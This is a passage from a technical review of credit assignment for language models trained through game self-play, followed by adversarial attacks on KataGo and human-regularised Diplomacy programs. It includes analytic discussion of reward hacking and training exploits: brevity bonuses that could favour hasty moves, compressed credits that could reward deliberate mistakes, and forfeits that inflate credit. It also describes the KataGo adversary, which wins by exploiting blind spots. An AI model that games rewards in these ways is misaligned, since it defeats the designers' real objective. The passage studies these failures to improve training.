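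b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R and A = R − b

Here *R* is the player's result and *A* is the credit for all of that player's turns in the game. This method is called *role-conditioned advantage estimation*.

Late in training, the first player won 62.4% of the games and the second player won 37.6%. If no games were drawn, their average results were about +0.25 and −0.25. The first player then gets 0.75 credit for a win and −1.25 for a loss, while the second player, who has the weaker seat, gets 1.25 for a win and −0.75 for a loss.

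Without the separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and were often just a move, such as "bet". Its score fell from 35% to 12% on mathematics problems and from 44% to 40% on general reasoning. With the baselines, replies stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues call the failure "thinking collapse", and variously place it at about 100, 150 and 200 training steps.

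They blame noisy updates, but the win rates above explain only part of this. Subtracting averages of +0.25 and −0.25 lowers the mean square of the credit by 6%. The individual games may have been more lopsided than the three-game average, in which case the baselines would have removed more noise.

The collapse looks like faulty learning rather than reward hacking, because the model trained without baselines learned to win more slowly than the one that kept reasoning.

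A running average also needs many games to become accurate. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 26 new games. Adding SPIRAL's three games and varying the rules, board sizes and notation produced 336 variants. A separate average for each seat in each variant would require 672 baselines, and training visits most variants only a few times. After five games, an average that starts at 0 and moves 5% of the way to each new result has covered only 23% of the distance to the true average.

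Their method, CRAB, combines recent results with a prediction:

b = (n·ȳ + κ·m) / (n + κ)

Here ȳ is the average result of the *n* other games in the current batch with the same rules, board size and seat. The prediction *m* comes from a linear model fitted to earlier batches, so it is available even for a variant that the language model has never played. Li and colleagues set κ to 4 and played each sampled variant five times, so *n* is also 4 and ȳ and *m* have equal weight. For example, if the other four games were three wins and a loss, ȳ is 0.5. If *m* is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win earns 0.7.

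CRAB then adds a value that the game's code computes for each position, so the baseline can differ from turn to turn. It outperformed SPIRAL's baselines but accounted for little of the total improvement. Imitating a larger model's games raised the average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play with CRAB raised it to 64.9.

### When points arrive during the game

Some games give rewards during play. MARSHAL trains on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, in which two players see each other's cards but not their own. They exchange hints and try to play cards in the right order. Both players get 1 point for each card either plays successfully, up to a total of 4.

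MARSHAL adds up the rewards from each turn to the end of the game, and then subtracts the average of these sums for that player's seat:

A_k = R_k − mean(R), where R_k = r_k + r_k₊₁ + … + r_K

Suppose the team scores after a player's second and fourth turns. The player's rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the sums of rewards from each turn onward are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The third turn gets no credit for the card played before it. Subtracting an average of 1.2 gives advantages of +0.8, +0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The fourth turn's credit is negative even though it led to a point, because fewer points remain to be won late in the game. Like any baseline, this does no harm on average, but it adds noise.

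The order of adding and normalising rewards matters. DeepSeek's earlier version of GRPO for rewards on individual steps normalises each reward first and then adds them up. Suppose one player wins in two turns and another in four, and each gets a reward of 1 on the last turn and 0 on the others. The average of all six rewards is 1/3. Subtracting it from each reward before adding gives the two-turn win 1 − 2/3 = +0.33 and the four-turn win 1 − 4/3 = −0.33, so the longer win gets negative credit only because it took more turns. MARSHAL adds the rewards first, so both wins have the same return and get an advantage of 0.

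In noughts and crosses and Kuhn Poker, the only reward is for the result, apart from small rewards for the format and length of replies. The sum is therefore almost the same for every turn, and MARSHAL's credit is hardly finer than SPIRAL's. Only Hanabi gives enough reward during play for the sum to differ much between turns.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by removing either the turn-level sums or the separate averages for each player. They also tested the trained models on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game that none of the models had trained on. The theoretical best score is 100. Where scores are paired, the first is for moving first and the second is for moving second.

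| Trained on | Version | Score on the training game | Score on Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Complete | 75.3 / 32.1 | 58.4 / 27.7 |
| | No turn-level sums | 74.6 / 24.2 | 48.3 / 41.3 |
| | No separate averages | 82.7 / 31.2 | 51.0 / 49.9 |
| Kuhn Poker | Complete | 79.0 / 22.5 | 63.9 / 62.1 |
| | No turn-level sums | 92.5 / 21.0 | 32.3 / 31.2 |
| | No separate averages | 75.4 / 19.6 | 35.7 / 21.5 |
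| Small Hanabi | Complete | 55.6 | 37.4 / 55.1 |
| | No turn-level sums | 53.2 | 54.8 / 47.8 |
| | No separate averages | 52.5 | 44.3 / 56.4 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that both parts are essential, but the results are mixed. The Kuhn Poker model without turn-level sums scored 13 points higher on its own game when moving first, a gap of only 0.033 chips per game. A player wins or loses at least one chip in every game of Kuhn Poker, so the standard error of the difference over 1,000 test games is at least 0.045 chips. The gap could easily be due to chance. The same model's loss on Leduc Hold'em was ten times larger in chips, although Leduc pots are also bigger.

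The drop in Hanabi was only 2 to 3 points, even though turn-level sums should matter most there. Yuan and colleagues have a good explanation for why the separate averages made little difference, which is that both players receive the same points, so their averages are similar anyway.

A model trained on all three games with SPIRAL's baselines scored 24.9 on small Hanabi, compared with 54.3 for MARSHAL. A model trained with MARSHAL on only the two competitive games scored 24.5, and the untrained model scored 30. The model trained with SPIRAL's baselines therefore learned nothing useful from Hanabi, which suggests a more serious failure than coarse credit.

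### Credit among teammates

Hanabi players share points, so a player can get a point without helping to earn it. For example, if one player discards a card at random and the other then plays a card correctly, both get a point. MARSHAL's averages do not distinguish that discard from a hint that made the play possible.

*Difference rewards*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed, compare the team's result with what it would have been if one player had done something else:

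Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(the same actions, but with player i's replaced by a default)

Here *G* is the team's reward. A related method, *counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients* (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the single default with an average over everything the player might have done:

Aᵢ = Q(s, all actions) − Σ πᵢ(u) · Q(s, the same actions, but with player i's replaced by u)

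*Q* is the expected team return, and the sum runs over the player's possible actions *u*, each weighted by its probability under the player's policy. The sum acts as a baseline, so subtracting it does not change which actions are best.

Suppose two allies defend a town. The team earns 4 if both fight, 3 if one fights and 0 if neither does, and each ally currently fights half the time. In one game, the first ally fights and the second stays home.

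| | Shared reward | Difference reward (default: stay home) | COMA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who fights | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) = +1.5 |
| Ally who stays home | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) = −0.5 |

The free rider gets the same shared reward as the fighter. Its difference reward is zero, and COMA penalises it because the team would have earned 4 if the free rider had fought.

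With a shared reward, the free rider can still learn to fight, but more slowly than with COMA. After subtracting the average team reward of 2.5, staying home earns +0.5 when the other ally fights and −2.5 when it does not, which average −1. COMA gives −0.5 and −1.5 in the same two cases, which also average −1. The other ally's choices cause only a third as much variation under COMA, so the free rider needs about a ninth as many games to average it out.

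Both methods require an estimate of what would have happened if the player had acted differently. COMA trains a value function that takes every player's action as input, and it can average over a player's alternative actions if there are only a few. A language model's action is a whole reply, and there are too many possible replies to list. A trainer could sample a few, or restart a Hanabi game from the same position with a discard instead of the hint. If the partner then fails to play the card, the trainer can credit the hint with the point. Each restart requires extra play, and the result applies only to that partner.

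### Grading the reasoning of a whole game

Sometimes the game is only a means to an end. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, want a model to learn reasoning from games that also helps with mathematics and programming. They change SPIRAL's credit for each game to

A = A_game · φ + β · ψ

The score φ, between 0 and 1, measures how general the reasoning is. Listing the cases and calculating expected values scores high, while "a bet usually means a strong card" scores low. The score ψ, between −1 and 1, measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. GPT-4 assigns both scores, and β is 0.2. All of a player's turns in a game receive the same credit, so this method does not identify the important moves.

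The formula oddly penalizes good reasoning more than bad reasoning in lost games. If A_game is +1 for a win, general and deepening reasoning (φ = 1, ψ = 1) earns 1.2, while narrow and deteriorating reasoning (φ = 0, ψ = −1) earns −0.2. If A_game is −1 for a loss, the good reasoning earns −0.8 and the bad reasoning still earns −0.2. If both kinds win half their games, the φ term averages to zero, and only ψ favors the better reasoning. The φ term makes the model learn more about winning from games in which it reasoned in general terms.

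Removing ψ lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by 6.7 percentage points and on AMC 2023 by 7.5. These tests have 30 and 40 problems, so the drops equal two and three problems, respectively. Raising β to 0.3 made training unstable.

Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's code on the starting model that Liu and colleagues had used. They report that the model's AMC score fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The two groups may have used different training and test settings, but the benefit of game training for mathematics depends on such settings.

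### Scoring each move with a solver

For some games, an ordinary program can judge every move exactly. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs, called *solvers*, for Minesweeper, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Rush Hour (sliding vehicles to free a blocked car). None of these games has an opponent.

Let N(s) be the smallest number of moves needed to win from state *s*. The solver's credit for a move is the drop in this distance:

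credit = N(before) − N(after)

The best move earns 1, a move that makes no progress earns 0, and a move that adds three steps to the solution earns −3. The credit is the change in the potential −N(s). In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible, so N becomes infinite. In that case, Wang and colleagues set the credit to −N(before).

That choice penalizes fatal mistakes less near the end of a puzzle. Ruining a puzzle that is 12 moves from completion earns −12, but ruining one that is 1 move away earns only −1. The solver also gives −1 to a harmless step backwards from that same position, although the two mistakes will lead to different final results.

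Large penalties could dominate training, so CAST compresses the credit with the function asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)). This turns 1 into 0.88, −1 into −0.88 and −12 into −3.18. CAST then divides by the root mean square of all the compressed values in the batch, which puts different games on a similar scale. It does not subtract the mean, so positive values still indicate progress and negative values indicate harm. The total credit for a turn is

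A_t = A_outcome + α · (compressed and scaled solver credit)

where A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage for winning or losing, and α sets the weight of the solver's credit.

Compression could in principle reward detours. The following test is the present author's calculation and not a result from Wang and colleagues. Suppose a move adds 5 steps to the solution, and the next five moves each recover one. Without compression, the credits are −5 + 5 × 1 = 0, so the detour gains nothing. With compression, they are

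asinh(−5) + 5 · asinh(1) = −2.31 + 4.41 = +2.1

CAST gives each solver credit only to its own turn, so the bad move gets −2.31 and each recovering move gets +0.88, before scaling. If CAST added these credits into a return, the bad move would receive +2.1 because the credits for the recovering moves would outweigh its penalty. A model could then learn to make mistakes in order to correct them. The solver's distance already accounts for the rest of the game, so judging the bad move doesn't require the later credits.

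The bad move's total credit can still be positive if the model goes on to win. In a GRPO group with one win and three losses, the winning attempt has an outcome advantage of +1.73. If the six moves above were the whole batch, scaling would change the bad move's solver credit from −2.31 to −1.86. With α = 0.5, its total would be 1.73 − 0.5 × 1.86 = +0.80. The solver's credit still makes the mistake's total lower than those of the other moves in that game.

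Wang and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, the solver's credit trains the model to imitate the solver in positions the model itself reaches. By contrast, a model trained only on the solver's own games rarely sees positions that follow a mistake. The proof assumes that solver advantages are at most about 1 in absolute value, so it does not cover the serious mistakes that compression is meant to handle.

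CAST did better than every other training method tested on all three games, including at difficulty levels the model had not trained on. It also reached DAPO's best performance in fewer training steps. Replacing the exact solver with a learned value network kept much of the benefit.

A solver's credit would be harder to compute in a game with an opponent, because the distance to a win depends on the opponent's replies. If the solver assumed perfect play, all nine opening moves in noughts and crosses would lead to a draw and get the same credit, even though some win more often than others against a player who makes mistakes. To credit those moves differently, the solver would need a model of the opponent, and the credit would be only as accurate as that model.

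### Dividing a turn's credit among its tokens

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, assign credit to turns and tokens together. They train a value function with two outputs, one for the state before each reply and one for the text before each token. The advantage of token *j* in turn *k* is

A_k,j = A_k(turn) + α · [A_k,j(token) − the average token advantage in that reply]

The bracket averages to zero over the reply, so the tokens' average credit equals the turn's credit. Suppose the turn's advantage is 0.5, α is 1 and three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their average is 0.3, so the final credits are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9.

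In practice, the important words cannot be separated this cleanly from a single game. Chen and colleagues set both the discount and λ to 1 for tokens, so each token's advantage is the final return minus the estimated value just before it. Suppose a negotiator's message contains a greeting, a price and a closing phrase, and the estimated values just before them are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 because the price improved the position. If the final return is 1, the advantages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, so the greeting gets as much credit as the price. Only an average over many conversations can show that the price mattered more.

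On household tasks and a simulated shopping site, combining the two levels produced higher success rates than using either alone. In Sokoban, the complete method solved 84.9% of puzzles with sparse rewards and 80.7% with dense rewards, which add intermediate rewards. These tasks have no opponent either.

### Hacks and failures during training

A language model can lose a game by writing a reply that the software can't read. MARSHAL gives a reward of 0.05 for each correctly formatted move and a penalty of −10 for an incorrectly formatted one, which also ends the game. The bonus is too small to make it worthwhile for the model to collect it instead of trying to win, since five valid moves earn only 0.25, compared with 2 for winning at noughts and crosses. The penalty is larger than the highest possible game score of 4, so early in training the model can gain more by learning to write valid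 replies than by learning to play well.

A reward for short replies is riskier because it can encourage hasty moves. MARSHAL's length penalty is, as printed, a bonus for brevity:

r = 0.5 · max(0, 1 − (length − 11)/(2048 − 11))

A reply of 11 tokens earns the full 0.5, and a reply of 2,048 tokens or more earns nothing. With the format bonus, the shortest valid reply earns 0.55. A player who makes five such moves and draws at noughts and crosses earns 2.75, more than the roughly 2.19 earned by a player who writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each of three moves and wins.

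Training did not get that far. Replies averaged 1,954 tokens without this reward and 1,700 with it, and doubling the reward reduced the average only to 1,657. The reward did help with the problem Yuan and colleagues were trying to solve, which was replies that ran too long and lost the game. For a model trained on noughts and crosses, it cut the share of small Hanabi games lost this way from 20.4% to 9.6% and raised the Hanabi score from 38.2 to 50.5.

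A player can also receive undeserved credit when its opponent makes an illegal move. At the start of SPIRAL's training, games lasted only 1.7 moves on average, although noughts and crosses takes at least five moves and Kuhn Poker at least two. The second player won 57% of the games, as expected if the first player often forfeited on its opening move. Liu and colleagues do not report how those games ended. If they were forfeits, the winner's moves earned full credit whatever their quality. The problem probably shrank as the model learned the rules, since the player who forfeited was penalised with a loss. Games averaged 9.6 moves by the end of training.

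When a language model writes the games too, it could write a faulty reward. Li and colleagues therefore keep the code that assigns rewards and hides private information fixed, and let the model write only the rules that determine legal moves, the next position and the winner. An error in the rule for the winner could still reward the wrong player, so a different model writes a second version of the game from the same description. Li and colleagues run both versions from the same random seeds and reject the game if any result differs.

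Training against a fixed opponent can raise the win rate without teaching the skills the designer wanted. Liu and colleagues trained one model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%. But a model trained against Gemini at Kuhn Poker averaged 33.4 on eight reasoning benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0, while self-play at the same game raised the average to 43.4. If the aim was to improve reasoning, the win rate against Gemini was a poor proxy for it.

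Yuan and colleagues found similar problems when they trained models against fixed opponents. A model trained against a search program at noughts and crosses beat that program more often than the self-play model did, but it was worse at Connect Four and scored 34.9 in a small version of Hanabi, compared with 50.5 for the self-play model. A model trained against an equilibrium player at Kuhn Poker lost every test game of noughts and crosses and Connect Four and scored 0 in Hanabi. The untrained model did much better at noughts and crosses, so the trained one may have been forfeiting with invalid replies. Self-play avoided this collapse in their experiments.

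## Weaknesses that self-play leaves and opponents exploit

Self-play gives a program an opponent that improves along with it but has the same blind spots. A program can play better than any professional and still lose to a strategy that its own copies never played, as the Go program KataGo did. In games with alliances, a program may also learn ways of cooperating that work only with its copies.

### Best responses and exploitability

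A *best response* to a policy is the policy that earns the highest expected return against it. The original policy's exploitability is the amount by which that return exceeds the game's equilibrium value. The best response to the earlier rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time is to always play paper. This earns 0.25 per game on average, so that player's exploitability is 0.25.

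Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so the best response is much easier to beat than the policy it defeats.

Nobody can calculate a best response in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any opponent that beats a program sets a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If the players take each color equally often, the equilibrium value of Go is 0 by symmetry. So a program that loses 97.3% of its games to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

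### Why rare positions stay misjudged

In two-player zero-sum games, idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium policy, which no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only a tiny part of a large game and concentrates on the positions that come up most often.

Suppose a program loses a game it was winning whenever it reaches a certain kind of position, which happens once in a million training games. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate in training by one in a million, while a small refinement that wins one extra game in a thousand would raise it 1,000 times as much. The policy gradient weights decisions by how often they occur, so it will favor the refinement.

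The value function has the same problem, because both sides in self-play tend to avoid the same positions. If the network rates a doomed group of stones as safe, the defender has no reason to rescue it and the attacker has no reason to attack it, so they don't play the game that would expose the error.

Self-play removes weaknesses that are easy to stumble on. The remaining ones are hard to find through normal play, so researchers have trained programs specifically to look for them.

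### Training an adversary against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They could run the network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers trained the adversary using a method similar to AlphaZero's, with two main changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas search in ordinary self-play uses the program's own network for both sides.

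The adversary started from random play and would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength network, so wins and losses alone would have taught it very little. It could still learn from lost games because it kept KataGo's additional training targets, such as which player will own each part of the board. The team also trained it first against earlier, weaker KataGo networks and moved to a harder one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Later they increased how much search KataGo used.

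### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones across the large area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, ending the game. The computer rules counted KataGo's area as nobody's territory because the adversary's stones were still in it.

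KataGo badly misjudged these positions. In 250 test games, it always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its final move, and it expected to win by 134.5 points on average. When it passed, it lost by about 86 points on average. The researchers suggest it misjudged the games because they looked very different from those in self-play. A neural network can judge such positions, since the adversary's score predictions were nearly exact.

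Whether this was a fair win is debatable. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, which would leave KataGo far ahead. But the win was legal under the rules the team had set KataGo to play by, and KataGo had trained on those rules. According to its developer, games under them made up between a few percent and 20% of its training data. The team had also switched off the optional features that help KataGo play under human scoring.

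Neither the adversary nor KataGo hacked its reward. The adversary found a weakness, as its designers intended, and KataGo was playing to win. If the designers had wanted a strong Go player and measured strength by win rate against KataGo, the same policy would have been a clear case of reward hacking, because it loses even to amateurs. A rematch under human scoring would show how much the wins depended on the counting rule.

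The weakness was easy to patch. When the team stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. Searching as few as 32 positions per move also protected KataGo from the adversary.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The team repeated the attack on the patched KataGo and found a more serious weakness, unrelated to how the players count points. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

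In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo when it searched relatively little, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured. In 25 wins when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the average was 8.4 moves. The adversary had apparently learned to set traps further ahead for opponents that search more.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
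|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo is already stronger than any human when it searches about 128 positions per move. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions where it was tested with a search of a billion. Every line of play in such a search relies on the same faulty value network.

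The adversary ranked at about the level of a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Ordinary amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This result is evidence against some researchers' claim that such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger.

People can copy the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without a computer's help, he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

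The attack also transfers to programs the adversary never trained against. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat those programs. Other players have since used the ring attack by hand against both programs and against FineArt and Sai.

### Three defences and what still beats them

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack team's website. But after further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

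In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each one, because a defence that stops only known attacks gives little protection. They also compared the compute used in training. An attacker can always win half its games by training a copy of the defender with the same compute the defender needed, so an attack is more worrying the less compute it takes.

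| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new adversary | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions (network of December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Chosen positions (network of May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
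| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first defence is KataGo's own training on chosen positions. By May 2024, this training had run for 1.4 years and made up a few tenths of a percent of its games, but a new adversary still beat KataGo with a larger, more elongated ring. The 91% in the table comes from a different attack, called the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

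For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary most of the time but lost to the last one, which used a ring around a very small group. An adversary trained without the intermediate rounds also learned a ring attack. This adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

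This defence made the program harder to attack but weaker at ordinary Go. The original network won 66% of its games against the defended one, a loss of about 115 Elo points.

The third defence tested an explanation that KataGo's developer had suggested. KataGo uses a *convolutional network*, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. It may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *vision transformer*, in which every part of the board can directly affect every other part. The program reached the level of top professionals but lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. It also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

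The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause. It is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer program had relatively little training. The adversary used more than four times as much compute as the program, although most of that went into earlier training against KataGo. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of convolution and transformer architectures against the original ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

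An amateur can defeat all the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring. The defended programs learned to handle particular rings but not this general rule. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent has the same strength and habits. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the figures do not cover later versions.

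They are more hopeful about training on many more attacks, because each known attack took little computation to defend against. The obstacle is finding new attacks, since training the adversaries in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly without training an adversary. Such a method would help only if it found sufficiently varied situations, since nearly all the successful attacks on KataGo used some form of ring.

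### Training against populations and leagues

Another approach is to train a program against many opponents from the start. The simplest source of opponents is the program's own past.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this helps. A program that always plays the best response to its latest policy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and its exploitability is 1 at every step. In *fictitious play*, the program responds to the average of all its past policies. If it starts with rock and switches moves whenever two responses are equally good, it then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper once. Over these ten rounds, it has played rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent can win at most 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game against that mixture, and this figure shrinks as the rounds continue.

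*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO, 2017) extends this idea to large games. It keeps a population of policies, finds a good mixture of them, trains a new policy to beat the mixture and adds it to the population. In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a *league*. The league contained past versions of the main players and "exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Exploiters are useful because they don't have to be good players in general, and the Go adversaries aren't either.

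Training against a population of opponents makes it harder for a program to forget how to beat old strategies, and it penalises tactics that work against only one opponent. Over its nine rounds of training, KataGo kept beating the earlier adversaries because its training data still included games against all of them.

The main drawback of training with a population of policies is the computation it requires. A method that chooses its mixture from a table of results must test every pair of policies. With 50 policies, that means 1,225 pairings, or 122,500 games at 100 games per pairing, in addition to training each new policy. A large population also doesn't help if all its members share a weakness. Both teams that attacked KataGo suggest that populations might make Go programs more robust, but neither tested the idea.

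Exploiters cause a further problem in games where players can gain by cooperating. An exploiter rewarded only for lowering its partner's score may do so by making both players score badly. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a game in which ordinary adversaries reduced every program's reward to zero by refusing to collect any coins. No partner trying to score well would do this, so it revealed nothing about the programs' weaknesses. The paper proposes allowing only adversaries whose play would be rational with some possible partner. Programs trained with such adversaries scored well against further attacks of the same kind.

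### Best response policy iteration in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players fight for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and players rarely succeed without such help. In the no-press version, players cannot exchange messages, so they can propose an alliance only through their moves.

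Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, began with a network that imitated human games and improved it with approximate best responses. A turn in Diplomacy has at least 10²¹ possible combinations of orders, so the program considers only a sample. It draws several sets of orders that the six opponents might give, and several candidate sets for itself. The estimated value of a candidate *c* is

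Q(c) = (1/B) · Σ V(position after c and the opponents' orders bₖ)

where V is the value network and the sum runs over the B sampled sets of opponents' orders. For example, suppose the program is choosing between an attack and a defence and has sampled three sets. If the attack leads to values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.26, its average is 0.22. If the defence leads to 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21, its average is 0.19, so the program attacks. It tests both candidates against the same three sets, which reduces the effect of luck.

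The program plays many games this way. The networks then learn to imitate the chosen orders and predict the results, and the process repeats. In one version, the program responds to its latest policy, while in another, FPPI-2, it responds to a past policy picked at random, as in fictitious play.

In Diplomacy, seven equal players would average 14.3% each. One FPPI-2 player averaged 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, an earlier network that imitated humans, while one DipNet player averaged only 0.8% against six copies of FPPI-2. FPPI-2 also did best against the other programs trained by reinforcement learning, but a related version, FPPI-1, did better against DipNet, averaging 26.4%. FPPI-1 keeps learning from responses made early in training, which may have kept it closer to human play.

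Averaging over past opponents did not make the programs safe from exploitation. The strongest exploiters that Anthony and colleagues found won 48% of their games against six copies of a trained program. The version that responded only to its latest policy also improved steadily, without the cycles seen in rock-paper-scissors. Anthony and colleagues attribute this partly to the randomness of the sampled responses.

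### Conventions that humans do not share

An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game does not lose on average to anyone, but this guarantee does not hold when success depends on cooperation. Many different conventions can work, and a program that learns from scratch may settle on one that no human uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares this to language, since programs that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

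The program DORA learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version and did very well in seven-player games with copies of itself, but it did poorly with players who behaved like humans. As in Hanabi, its conventions suited the copies of itself it had trained with.

Starting from human play is not enough to prevent this. Another program, DNVI, began by imitating humans and then learned through self-play, but it predicted human moves less accurately as training went on.

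### Planning with a penalty for unusual moves

Bakhtin and colleagues kept their new program, Diplodocus, close to human play throughout training. They used a KL penalty in which the reference policy τ is a network that imitates human players. Each player *i* in the program's planning maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program plans each turn by repeatedly adjusting every player's policy in response to the others. At each step, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to

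exp{ [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }

Here Q(a) is the average score action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far, and κ is a number that shrinks as planning continues.

Suppose humans choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B would earn 0.02 more. Once κ is close to 0, the ratio of B's probability to A's is exp(0.02/λ) times the human ratio of 1/9.

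| Penalty strength λ | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% |

A strong penalty for departing from human play makes the player follow human habits unless another order brings a large gain, while a weak penalty lets it choose the better order almost regardless of what humans do.

Diplodocus plans as if each of the other players had a randomly drawn λ, because how carefully they choose their moves is unknown. In most turns of the test games, it drew their λ from the four values in the table and played with λ = 0.0001 itself. It therefore modeled the others as ranging from habitual to calculating, while choosing its own orders mainly for their expected score. On the first turn it used stronger penalties to make its openings more varied and more human.

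In training, the Diplodocus-Low version drew λ from 0.0001 and 0.1, and the Diplodocus-High version drew it from 0.01 and 0.1. The self-play games therefore stayed near the positions that humans reach, and the value function learned to evaluate those positions.

### The human tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The people received an hourly wage whatever their results, to discourage collusion.

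| Program | Average score | Elo rating | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | −20 | 32 |

BRBot is a best response to the network that imitates humans. It trained with no penalty on its own play, while the other six players imitated humans almost exactly.

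Each program played only 50 games, and the margins are one standard error. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, or about 2.8 standard errors, so human data very probably helped. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament alone does not clearly separate the two or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

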